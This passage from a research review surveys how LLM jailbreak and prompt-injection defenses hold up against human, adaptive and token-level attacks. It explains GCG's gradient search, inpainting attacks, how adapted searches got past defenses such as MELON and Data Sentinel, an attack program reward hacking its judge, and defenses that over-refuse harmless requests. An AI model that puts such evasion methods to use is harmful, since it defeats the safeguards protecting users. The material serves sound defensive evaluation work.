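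$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. The filter blocks any text above some threshold. Token-level search tends to produce strings that no one would write, so their perplexity is very high and the filter catches them easily.

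A fluent request for help with a poisoning has about the same perplexity as a fluent request for help with a cake. A person who writes normal prose therefore passes the filter without trying to evade it, and so does a program like PAIR. A score of zero for GCG behind a perplexity filter is almost no evidence of how the system would do against people. It may not even be good evidence about GCG for long, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention that other researchers have modified GCG to produce strings with low perplexity.

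Li and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their study of human red-teamers. A filter might have stopped some of the successful attacks, because the red-teamers sometimes hid harmful content among odd symbols or look-alike letters. It would have had little effect on attacks written in plain English.

### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Form can matter on the output side too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. A language model computes the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ one token at a time:

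$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The probabilities of the first few tokens determine whether the answer opens with an apology or with help. If training has changed mainly those probabilities, the ones for later tokens are still close to what they were before. An answer that has started out helpfully will then tend to continue that way, because training did not make the model likely to stop in the middle.

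This would explain why very different attacks work. GCG searches for a string that makes a compliant opening probable, and the model then continues from that opening. A person can get a compliant opening in other ways, such as asking for an answer in a format that begins harmlessly. One can also occur by chance. *MixAT* describes a test in which a defended Llama 3 model answered each harmful prompt ten times at different randomness settings. More randomness hardly changed the average attack success rate, but it raised the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. The paper connects this with earlier work that found that a model's robustness depends heavily on the first few tokens it generates.

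DERTA trains a model to refuse at any point in an answer, yet it was the weakest against human attackers of the four defenses in Li and colleagues' study. If shallow refusal were the main problem, this training should have helped a great deal. One poor result doesn't refute that theory, since DERTA may just be a weak version of a good idea. But a model that can stop halfway through an answer still has to detect that something is wrong, and it has no reason to stop if an attacker makes the whole exchange look innocent.

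### Defenses that trained on no particular attack

Training on a narrow set of attacks can't fully explain why humans break these defenses more often than automated attacks do. To avoid overfitting, Li and colleagues excluded defenses like R2D2 that developers had optimized against one attack. People still broke both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) far more often than automated attacks did. LAT is the clearer example because its training doesn't require jailbreak prompts.

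However, a defense trained without attack data can still depend on the requests in its training set. Li and colleagues point out that developers often do refusal training on short, single-turn conversations. Such data also tends to state the harmful aim plainly. In the adversarial training formula, LAT makes the neighborhood $N(x)$ more general but leaves the dataset $D$ unchanged. A request that emerges over several messages, or that sits inside a long document, is far from everything in $D$. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because their red-teamers were free to change the length, the number of turns and the wording all at once.

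*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested similar defenses with single-message attacks and no human attackers. Its strongest attack, called inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas an ordinary model only continues from left to right. The attacker starts with a harmful answer and has the diffusion model fill in a question that would plausibly have come before it. The table shows the share of 100 JailbreakBench requests for which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N, in the third column, sends many random variations of the same request.

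| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Mixed training (with GCG) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

LAT and circuit breakers perform well in the first two columns but much worse in the fourth. The rates aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' human results, because the requests and the judge were different. But they show that a program can find a major weakness in these defenses without a human attacker or a long conversation, by asking the question in enough different natural ways.

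Hu and colleagues explain the failure with two kinds of risk. Let $\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)$ be the worst loss in the neighborhood of a request $x$ with harmful answer $y$, and let $q$ be the true distribution of such pairs in natural language:

$$\mathcal{R}_{pop}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)\big]\qquad \mathcal{R}_{emp}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

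Adversarial training lowers the second quantity, in the hope that it is close to the first. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have mostly worked on finding the worst point in each neighborhood and have neglected how few neighborhoods $D$ covers. Hu and colleagues also divide prompts into model-specific ones, such as GCG strings, which exploit the quirks of one network, and data-specific ones, which tend to precede harmful answers in ordinary text. Because models learn from much the same text, data-specific prompts should work on many of them. In their tests, inpainting prompts made for one Llama model transferred to five other models far better than GCG strings or Best-of-N variations did.

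### Training on a wider range of attacks

If defenses fail because they were trained on too few kinds of attack, training on more kinds should help. *MixAT* tests this by paraphrasing a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then shifting the numbers that represent the paraphrase inside the model in the direction most likely to produce a harmful answer. Half the training batches use both steps, and the rest use only the shift. The table compares versions of Zephyr on 40 HarmBench behaviors. The average covers the unmodified request and six attacks, and the last column counts a behavior as broken if any of the seven worked.

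| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | Fixed human templates | Average of the seven | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 90% | 100.0% |
| GCG only (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 21% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 22% | 77.5% |
| Mixed | 12.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixed, with some GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2% | 7.5% |

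R2D2 and the model trained only on paraphrases have nearly the same average and exactly the same worst case, but each is strong against the attacks that the other is weak against. So training on fluent English can leave a model just as narrow as training on gibberish.

Mixed training did much better, including on attacks that weren't in its training data, such as PAIR and the human templates. Updating the attacks as the model changed also helped. When the same method used attacks prepared in advance against the original model, the at-least-one rate doubled, to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. With only 40 behaviors, though, 15% means six successes, and a few more or fewer would change the results considerably. Mixed training also reduced the share of harmless requests that the Llama model answered, from 98% to 40% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

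The 77% in Hu and colleagues' table came from a version of the same method. It had appeared to nearly solve the problem when tested against the attacks in its own paper, but a new family of prompts then broke it on most requests.

Hu and colleagues then ran adversarial training on the new family, using the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts generated by inpainting for each of 100 behaviors. The at-least-one rate fell to 36% on Llama 3 8B. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B it fell to 18%, compared with 75% for mixed training. Going from one prompt per behavior to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. The prompts also had to be effective. When the model was trained on 16 prompts that had failed even against an undefended model, inpainting attacks succeeded 61% of the time.

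But the new method's advantage in the test came from inpainting attacks, and inpainting had also generated its training data. On the Llama model, the new method did slightly worse than mixed training when attacked with GCG and PAIR, neither of which it had trained on. The main tests also left out past-tense requests and translations, the two simple exploits that Hu and colleagues use to motivate their work. Their results are therefore better evidence of what is wrong with older defenses than that the new one generalizes. Hu and colleagues also prove that if the diffusion model imitates real language closely enough, the risk that training lowers is close to $\mathcal{R}_{pop}$. Even with a perfect imitation, though, $\mathcal{R}_{pop}$ is an average over natural requests, and an attacker can choose an unnatural one.

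Another approach is to let the attacks change automatically during training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender while a second model judges who won. They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own play, the defender responds safely to any adversarial input. That would solve the worst-case problem, but the proof doesn't show that real training reaches the equilibrium. The largest safety improvement they report across 14 benchmarks is 95%, and the typical improvement is smaller.

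Other researchers have extended the training data from single messages to conversations. *X-Teaming* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 14,000 multi-turn attack conversations. Multi-turn attacks then succeeded 20.8% of the time on average, compared with 29.0% for the same model trained on an earlier multi-turn dataset. The training barely helped against a benchmark of single-turn jailbreaks, which succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the baseline model and 27.3% for the model trained on the earlier dataset. *TRACE* (2026) reports better transfer from training a model to reason about the course of a whole conversation, treating a single message as a one-message conversation. This lowered the success rates of seven attacks on both a Llama and a Qwen model, and the protection held against a strong single-turn attacker that invents its own strategies.

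Any list of attack families used for training may be too short. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes that role play, changes of topic and false reasoning exploit largely separate weaknesses, so a model that resists one can still fall to another. Some designers have therefore tried to build defenses without attack examples. *Steering Beyond the Support* proposes simulating a jailbroken model's internal states directly, without knowing how an attack would produce them.

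The best evidence that narrow data can be enough comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026). This defense selects a few of the model's attention heads, the parts that control which earlier tokens influence the next one, and changes how strongly they act. When the training data included plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, the defended model rejected 96.6% of attacks on average. It rejected 96.4% when trained on plain requests alone, 97.2% on GCG alone, and 98.3% on human-written jailbreaks alone. None of these narrower sets caused the large drop that R2D2's history would suggest. Perhaps adjusting a few heads strengthens the model's existing ability to recognize harm, whereas R2D2's training had to build refusal almost from nothing. But these results come from the defense's own designers, and averages can hide a weakness to one kind of attack, as with the invented defense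 that rejected 96% on average but let through 60% of family B.

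## What happens when the automated attack is adapted to the defense?

A near-zero attack success rate can mean that a defense is strong, or only that the attack was poorly suited to it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested this by adapting automated attacks to 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. Against most of the 12, the adapted attacks succeeded on more than 90% of targets.

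### Two tests that a weak defense can pass

Designers usually test a defense in one of two ways. The first is to replay a static set of attacks from earlier work. Those attacks are public, so the designers may have trained the defense on them or on similar attacks, and the underlying model may resist them anyway. AgentDojo, for instance, comes with a fixed template that presents the attacker's task as an important instruction. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, this template never hijacked an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a defense that did nothing would have had a 0% attack success rate on that model. But a search program that kept rewriting its injections hijacked the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

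The second way is to run a published search algorithm at its default settings and with a small query budget. The search responds to the model, but its inventors chose what it searches for before the defense existed. Gradient attacks such as GCG usually look for an input that makes one fixed, compliant opening probable. A defense that makes that opening useless gets a low ASR, even if the model would give the same harmful answer after a different opening. Testers also have a good reason to stop early. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens.

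Low scores of this kind also mislead designers who use them to choose between designs. In an invented example, design A recognizes the wording of known attacks. Its ASR is 1% on a static set and 95% against an attack adapted to it. Design B makes the model somewhat less willing to follow any instruction it finds in data, and its rates are 15% and 60%. Anyone who chooses by the static score picks A. Designers make the same kind of choice each time they tune a setting, so they can end up with a defense that suits the test even if they never train on it. Consistent with this, *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running many prompt injection defenses on many benchmarks, found that defenses that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

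### Twelve defenses under fitted attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense with whichever of their attacks they expected to work best. The benchmarks also differed, so the rows below can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Fitted attack | ASR per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompts | Spotlighting | Evolutionary search | above 95% |
| Added prompts | Prompt sandwiching | Evolutionary search | above 95% |
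| Added prompts | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Classifier safeguard | Protect AI | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Classifier safeguard | PromptGuard | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Classifier safeguard | Model Armor | Evolutionary search | 90% |
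| Classifier safeguard | PIGuard | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret | MELON | Evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

RPO adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks, and a gradient attack did almost as well against it (96%). StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions inside data. Data Sentinel accepts incoming data only if a separate detector model can still repeat a hidden key.

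Several of these defenses had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1% against AgentDojo's attacks, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%.

The AgentDojo results for individual models are more informative than the headline rates. Each rate below is a share of about 80 scenarios, except "user tasks completed", which covers the whole benchmark.

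| Defense | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
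| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Spotlighting barely protected Gemini 2.5 Pro even against the fixed template, which succeeded 28% of the time with the defense and 30% without it. Spotlighting's 1% came from a different model, MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of attacks with no added defense, so that low rate is mostly due to the model. PIGuard and MELON stopped the template completely on Gemini, but the search got past them in 71% and 89% of scenarios, respectively.

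PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the injections that got past the classifiers read like routine office notes, with no visible attempt to override the user, so a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of harmless text.

### Knowledge, score and budget

Adapting an attack meant giving the attacker information about the defense, a score that measured progress against it, and enough tries. MELON is one of the few defenses for which the effect of the information can be separated from the effects of the other two. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. A successful attack therefore has to trigger the call in the first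 run but not in the second.

On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search found successful injections in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the defense's paper and code, it quickly found injections that applied only if the agent was doing the user's real task, and the rate rose to 95%. Most of the successful attacks were therefore possible without knowing MELON's replacement instruction, which its designers could object was meant to be secret.

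The score mattered a great deal against Data Sentinel because the attacker had to leave the detector able to repeat its key while also making the target model do the wrong task. Nasr and colleagues combined both goals in one score and gave the first one and a half times the weight of the second. The attacker's first attempts were crude and all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then improved rapidly until it settled on text that redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

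Query budget mattered less than one might expect. Against spotlighting on Gemini, a successful search took a median of 14 queries, a tiny fraction of what GCG uses at its standard settings. The comparison slightly favors the search, because a large language model wrote each of its candidates. Even so, 14 queries is few enough to show that the defense's earlier low attack success rate came from using attacks that weren't adapted to it, not from a lack of computing power.

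### How much of the human lead came from the test

Circuit breakers have the longest test record. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested them with six standard automated attacks, which together succeeded on 8.3% of behaviors, while human attackers succeeded on 51.7%.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post written a few days after the defense's code came out, suggested a reason for the programs' poor results. Every attack in the defense's own evaluation tried to make the model start its reply with a particular compliant sentence. The post tried a different kind of opening and succeeded with the fourth one. It tested only one request, and a critic in the discussion objected that the attack had been tuned on the same example used to report success. The critic wanted to know how much extra work the defense forces on an attacker, and said that requiring four times as many runs would still be a very good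 result. The post's team replied that a working opening had been very easy to find, though they also thought circuit breakers generalized better than most defenses they had seen. Another reader argued that a single failure is informative when a defense is supposed to hold in the worst case. One success refutes a claim of immunity but doesn't show how much extra work the defense creates for an attacker.

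A larger experiment followed in February 2025, when Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's search as it was and changed the score. The usual attack and the new one solve different problems:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ P(y_{\text{fixed}}\mid \tilde x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\tilde x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid \tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

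Here $\tilde x$ is the attacking input, $y_{\text{fixed}}$ is a compliant opening written in advance, and $R(y)$ is a judge model's rating of how harmful the answer $y$ is. An input can solve the first problem very well and still fail as an attack. In one case, GCG gave a small Gemma model a better than 60% chance of starting with the desired opening, but the model then finished the answer harmlessly. The new score instead uses a handful of answers, most of them written by the target model, and favors input changes that make the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. With this change, GCG's success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench's plain requests rose from 2% to 50%.

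Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate later that year. The requests, judges and access differed between these studies, so their rates are not directly comparable. But a program that was nearly useless against circuit breakers reached about the human level once it had a better score to optimize, and a different program then exceeded that level. Much of the human lead in 2024 therefore came from the choice of programs rather than from anything only people can do.

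The programs still relied on people to choose which attack to use on each defense, write its scoring function, and supply the description of the defense. Nasr and colleagues also reviewed the strategies their search had used and noticed none that was completely new to the literature or the internet. So the result is good evidence that a program can apply known ideas to a new defense, but weaker evidence that it can replace the people who come up with those ideas.

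Adaptation did not close the whole gap either. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues conclude that added prompts protect a model no better than having no defense, but spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit that well, since the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with it and 75% without any defense. A difference of 28 points over 80 scenarios is too large for sampling error alone, although the search also varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues predict that more parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini too, but people in their competition actually broke all 29 scenarios that were also given to the search.

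The 12 defenses also leave out an important kind, systems such as CaMeL that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because an injection would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already been through this with programs that label pictures. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. People are bad at finding such changes by hand, but a program can find them easily by computing how the classifier's loss $L$ depends on each pixel and repeatedly moving the image in the direction that raises it:

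$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls the image back to within an allowed distance of the original.

Many early defenses worked by making the gradient $\nabla L$ useless. Some inserted a processing step that has no gradient. Others altered the image at random, so each gradient pointed in a different direction. The attack then failed, although the harmful changes still existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how to repair the attack in each case. For a step without a gradient, they ran the image through the real defense but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. For random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many alterations. Of nine defenses accepted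 at a leading conference that year, seven depended on useless gradients. The repaired attacks broke six completely and one partly.

Adversarial training held up better. One version, which searched for the most damaging small change to each image during training, kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says it scales badly and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

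Designers responded by testing adaptively, which almost none had done in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defenses they selected from the main conferences. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but the designers had often borrowed an attack adapted to a different defense or used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues offered their results to all the designers before publication. One group never answered, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

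No human attacker was involved in any of this, although people used their skill to fit the programs to the defenses. A defense can therefore look strong under a weak test and fail under a good one without any special human talent for attacking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which may be too strong. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that assembles an attack for a given defense from reusable parts. The tool found clearly more adversarial examples than the best standard test on 10 of 24 defenses and did about as well or better on the rest.

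Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a broken test. One is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of its changes, when it should succeed every time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed a similar sign in a language model defense. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) had tested that defense with a white-box attack that freely changes the numbers representing the input words, and reported success rates of only 9.6% on a Llama model and 15.7% on a Mistral model. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's update rule and starting text, and the rates rose above 50%. When they also sampled 20 answers per request during the attack, it succeeded on every request. They acknowledge that this attack is unrealistic against closed models, because outsiders can't set those numbers.

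### Why the lesson did not carry over

In image classification, an attack program could measure its progress exactly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this is much harder with language models. No formula defines "harmful", so an attacker has to optimize a stand-in, such as a compliant opening to the model's reply. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change it in tiny steps, and gradient methods come close to random search. The input also has no agreed limit. With images, researchers could compare defenses against all changes up to a certain size, but a jailbreak can be any text of any length.

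For language models, the standard automated attack stopped being the strongest one. The usual gradient attack on an image classifier in 2020 was close to the best available, but GCG was not close to the best attack on a chat model in 2024, even though the testing routine looked the same. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers approached language models as if they were another vision problem, and that adaptive testing is now in a worse state than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

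### When the program attacks the judge

Reward hacking is when a program exploits a mistake in how it is scored. The attacker in the StruQ experiment did this when it learned to repeat a string. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at how often automated judges make this possible, using 6,642 human-labeled answers from four open models under five attacks. The paper distinguishes two ways of exploiting a judge. Some attacks sample thousands of answers and benefit from the judge's errors by chance. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, then 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, and with 10,000 a false success is practically certain. Other attacks exploit the judge more directly by using its rating as their score, so the search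 favors answers the judge overrates. The paper's example is the REINFORCE version of GCG. The 50% success rate that Geisler and colleagues reported for this attack against circuit breakers may therefore be too high.

An automated judge had marked all 6,642 answers as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that number, but it also says that labels become rarer as harmfulness rises, which fits the count.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. This understates their overall accuracy, because the selection leaves out the easy cases, which the first judge had correctly marked as harmless. But a reported success rate depends on the harder answers that remain.

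Bad judging can also inflate a defense's score. Rando and colleagues point out that an output filter similar to the judge will block exactly the answers the judge would have counted as harmful, so it will score nearly perfectly while harmful answers that both miss still get through. The AgentDojo results are much less exposed to these errors because ordinary code checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

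### Adaptive tests by other groups

Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2018 and 2020 papers on image classifiers, of *Position*, and of the study of 12 defenses, so confirmation from other researchers is useful, and there is a fair amount of it for prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defenses tested, with success rates above 50%. *PIArena* found that its own adaptive attack did much better than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a small Qwen model to compare static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses, most of them also in Nasr and colleagues' study. It also warns that a defense chosen for its score against static attacks can fail once an attacker optimizes against it, and it proposes a new defense meant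 to withstand such attackers.

One kind of defense did hold in an adaptive test from April 2026. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to invent and refine attacks over hundreds of rounds, each meant to extract secrets from a protected model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but the filter's task was unusually easy because its designers knew exactly which secrets to look for. No list of forbidden strings would cover harmful advice, which can take endless forms.

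Defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model, such as CaMeL, may have a similar advantage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test them against an attacker who knows the security policy and optimizes against it. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether these defenses would hold against a strong attacker of that kind. A defense that passes one test may still fail a later one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that more capable models write more complex injections, so the same test becomes harder to pass when a newer model does the attacking.

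## What can token-level search find, and what does it miss?

Designers who test a defense with a published algorithm often choose GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and it succeeded against open chat models that earlier algorithms had rarely broken. GCG adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and improves the string one token at a time. The result is usually a string that no person would write, so a perplexity filter catches it easily. Because of how it searches, GCG rarely produces anything like the attacks that people do write.

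### The problem GCG solves

A search program needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its reply with a fixed affirmative phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. They expected a model that had opened this way to go on to supply the harmful content. Using the probability of one particular harmful answer would have required an exact wording when many would do. The phrase repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise make a friendly first word likely just by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

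Let $x_{1:n}$ be the whole input, $\mathcal{I}$ the positions of the suffix within it, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $x^\star$ the $H$ tokens of the target phrase. GCG tries to solve

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal I}\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal I|}}\ \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}),\qquad \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the target phrase is likely. Only the suffix may change, so the request keeps its original wording throughout.

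Running the model on every possible swap would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to pick promising ones. It represents the token at position $i$ as a list of $V$ numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other. The gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to this list has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and it gives an estimate of the loss after replacing the current token $x_i$ with another token $v$:

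$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i\to v})\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+g_{i,v}-g_{i,x_i}$$

For each position in the suffix, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient entries. It then draws 512 random swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. In the published algorithm, it makes this swap even if the new suffix is slightly worse than the current one. The standard setup repeats this process 500 times.

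### How much of the space a run covers

With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes. Swapping one token can produce $20\times 32{,}000=640{,}000$ of them. GCG shortlists 5,120 of these and tests 512. Even the 256,000 tests in a full run are fewer than half the number of suffixes one swap away from the starting point.

A search doesn't need to cover the whole space, because working suffixes are common in it. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept every candidate that GCG sampled while attacking the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For each request that the attack broke, they found more than 12,000 working suffixes on average. Any suffix can also be turned into any other with at most 20 swaps. But GCG has to choose each swap by its immediate effect on the loss, and for many useful suffixes, no sequence of swaps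 leading to them lowers the loss at every step.

### Swaps that the gradient gets wrong

GCG's shortlists depend on the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a tiny change, but replacing a whole token is not a tiny change. Suppose the loss on the straight line from the old token ($t=0$) to the new one ($t=1$) is $f(t)=2-t+3t^2$. The slope at the start is $-1$, so the estimated loss for the new token is 1, while the real loss is 4.

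GCG catches this kind of error when it runs the model on the candidate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on that check to replace the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, since a poor estimate then only wastes some tests. These tests take most of GCG's running time, according to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024). But GCG never tests a token that the gradient ranks too low, such as 300th at its position, even if that token would have helped a great deal.

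Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, measured how much this weakens the attack. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who ran the red-teaming study.) Each block of a transformer, the usual design for language models, passes its input straight on and adds a correction, so the gradient has a part from each path. On the Llama 2 chat model, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks, and the direct path had much more effect on the loss. Li, Guo and colleagues gave less weight to the part from the correction path and combined this with a second adjustment. The share of suffixes that made the model produce the exact target phrase rose from 54% to 87%, and the ASR per request rose from 38% to 68%. The model was the same and the new method needed about as much computation, so GCG's original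 38% had understated how easily the model would break.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out another flaw in GCG. GCG ranks tokens by both the direction and the size of the change, so a token far away in the model's internal space can outrank one that lies in a better direction.

### Why swaps can't cross from one framing to another

Even with a perfect gradient, token-level search would face a harder problem, which is that reaching a better attack can require passing through worse ones. Suppose two coherent 20-token passages each put a request in a different setting and have no token in common at any position. The first has a loss of 2.0 and the second a loss of 0.5, so the second is the better attack. There are about a million ways to mix them by taking each position's token from one passage or the other, and nearly all of these mixtures are nonsense. Swapping one token puts a wrong word in the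 first passage, and swapping ten leaves half of each passage. If every mixture has a loss above 3, every route through them from the first passage to the second starts by raising the loss.

A suffix $x$ is a *local optimum* when no single swap improves it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)\le\mathcal{L}(x')\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ that differs from }x\text{ in one token}$$

A search that only accepts improvements stops there. When all 512 of its candidates are worse than the current suffix, GCG can still move to the least bad one, but nothing steers that move toward the second passage. A person who switches framings writes the new passage from scratch and never has to send the mixtures. Programs that use a language model to propose whole messages can do the same.

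Token swaps can sometimes produce meaningful text. Zou and colleagues found fragments of readable instructions in some of their suffixes, and one was close to a request for the target phrase. They had the impression that this happened more often when they optimized a suffix for several requests and models at once. But these fragments were only a few words long, surrounded by junk, and fell far short of a consistent scenario.

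More starting points help because separate runs can end in different places. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) keeps GCG's way of choosing token swaps but spreads the work over many short runs and continues from selected results. A bad local optimum is still just as hard to leave, but getting stuck in one wastes less work.

GCG also doesn't change the request itself, and a small experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that this limits it. Some requests still failed against GPT-3.5 with a GCG suffix attached. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each, and nearly all of them then worked. Often it was enough to ask for a tutorial instead of instructions. The suffix presumably still helped, and the model dates from 2023, but these requests worked only after a change that any fluent speaker could make and that GCG's search space excludes.

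### A likely opening is not a harmful answer

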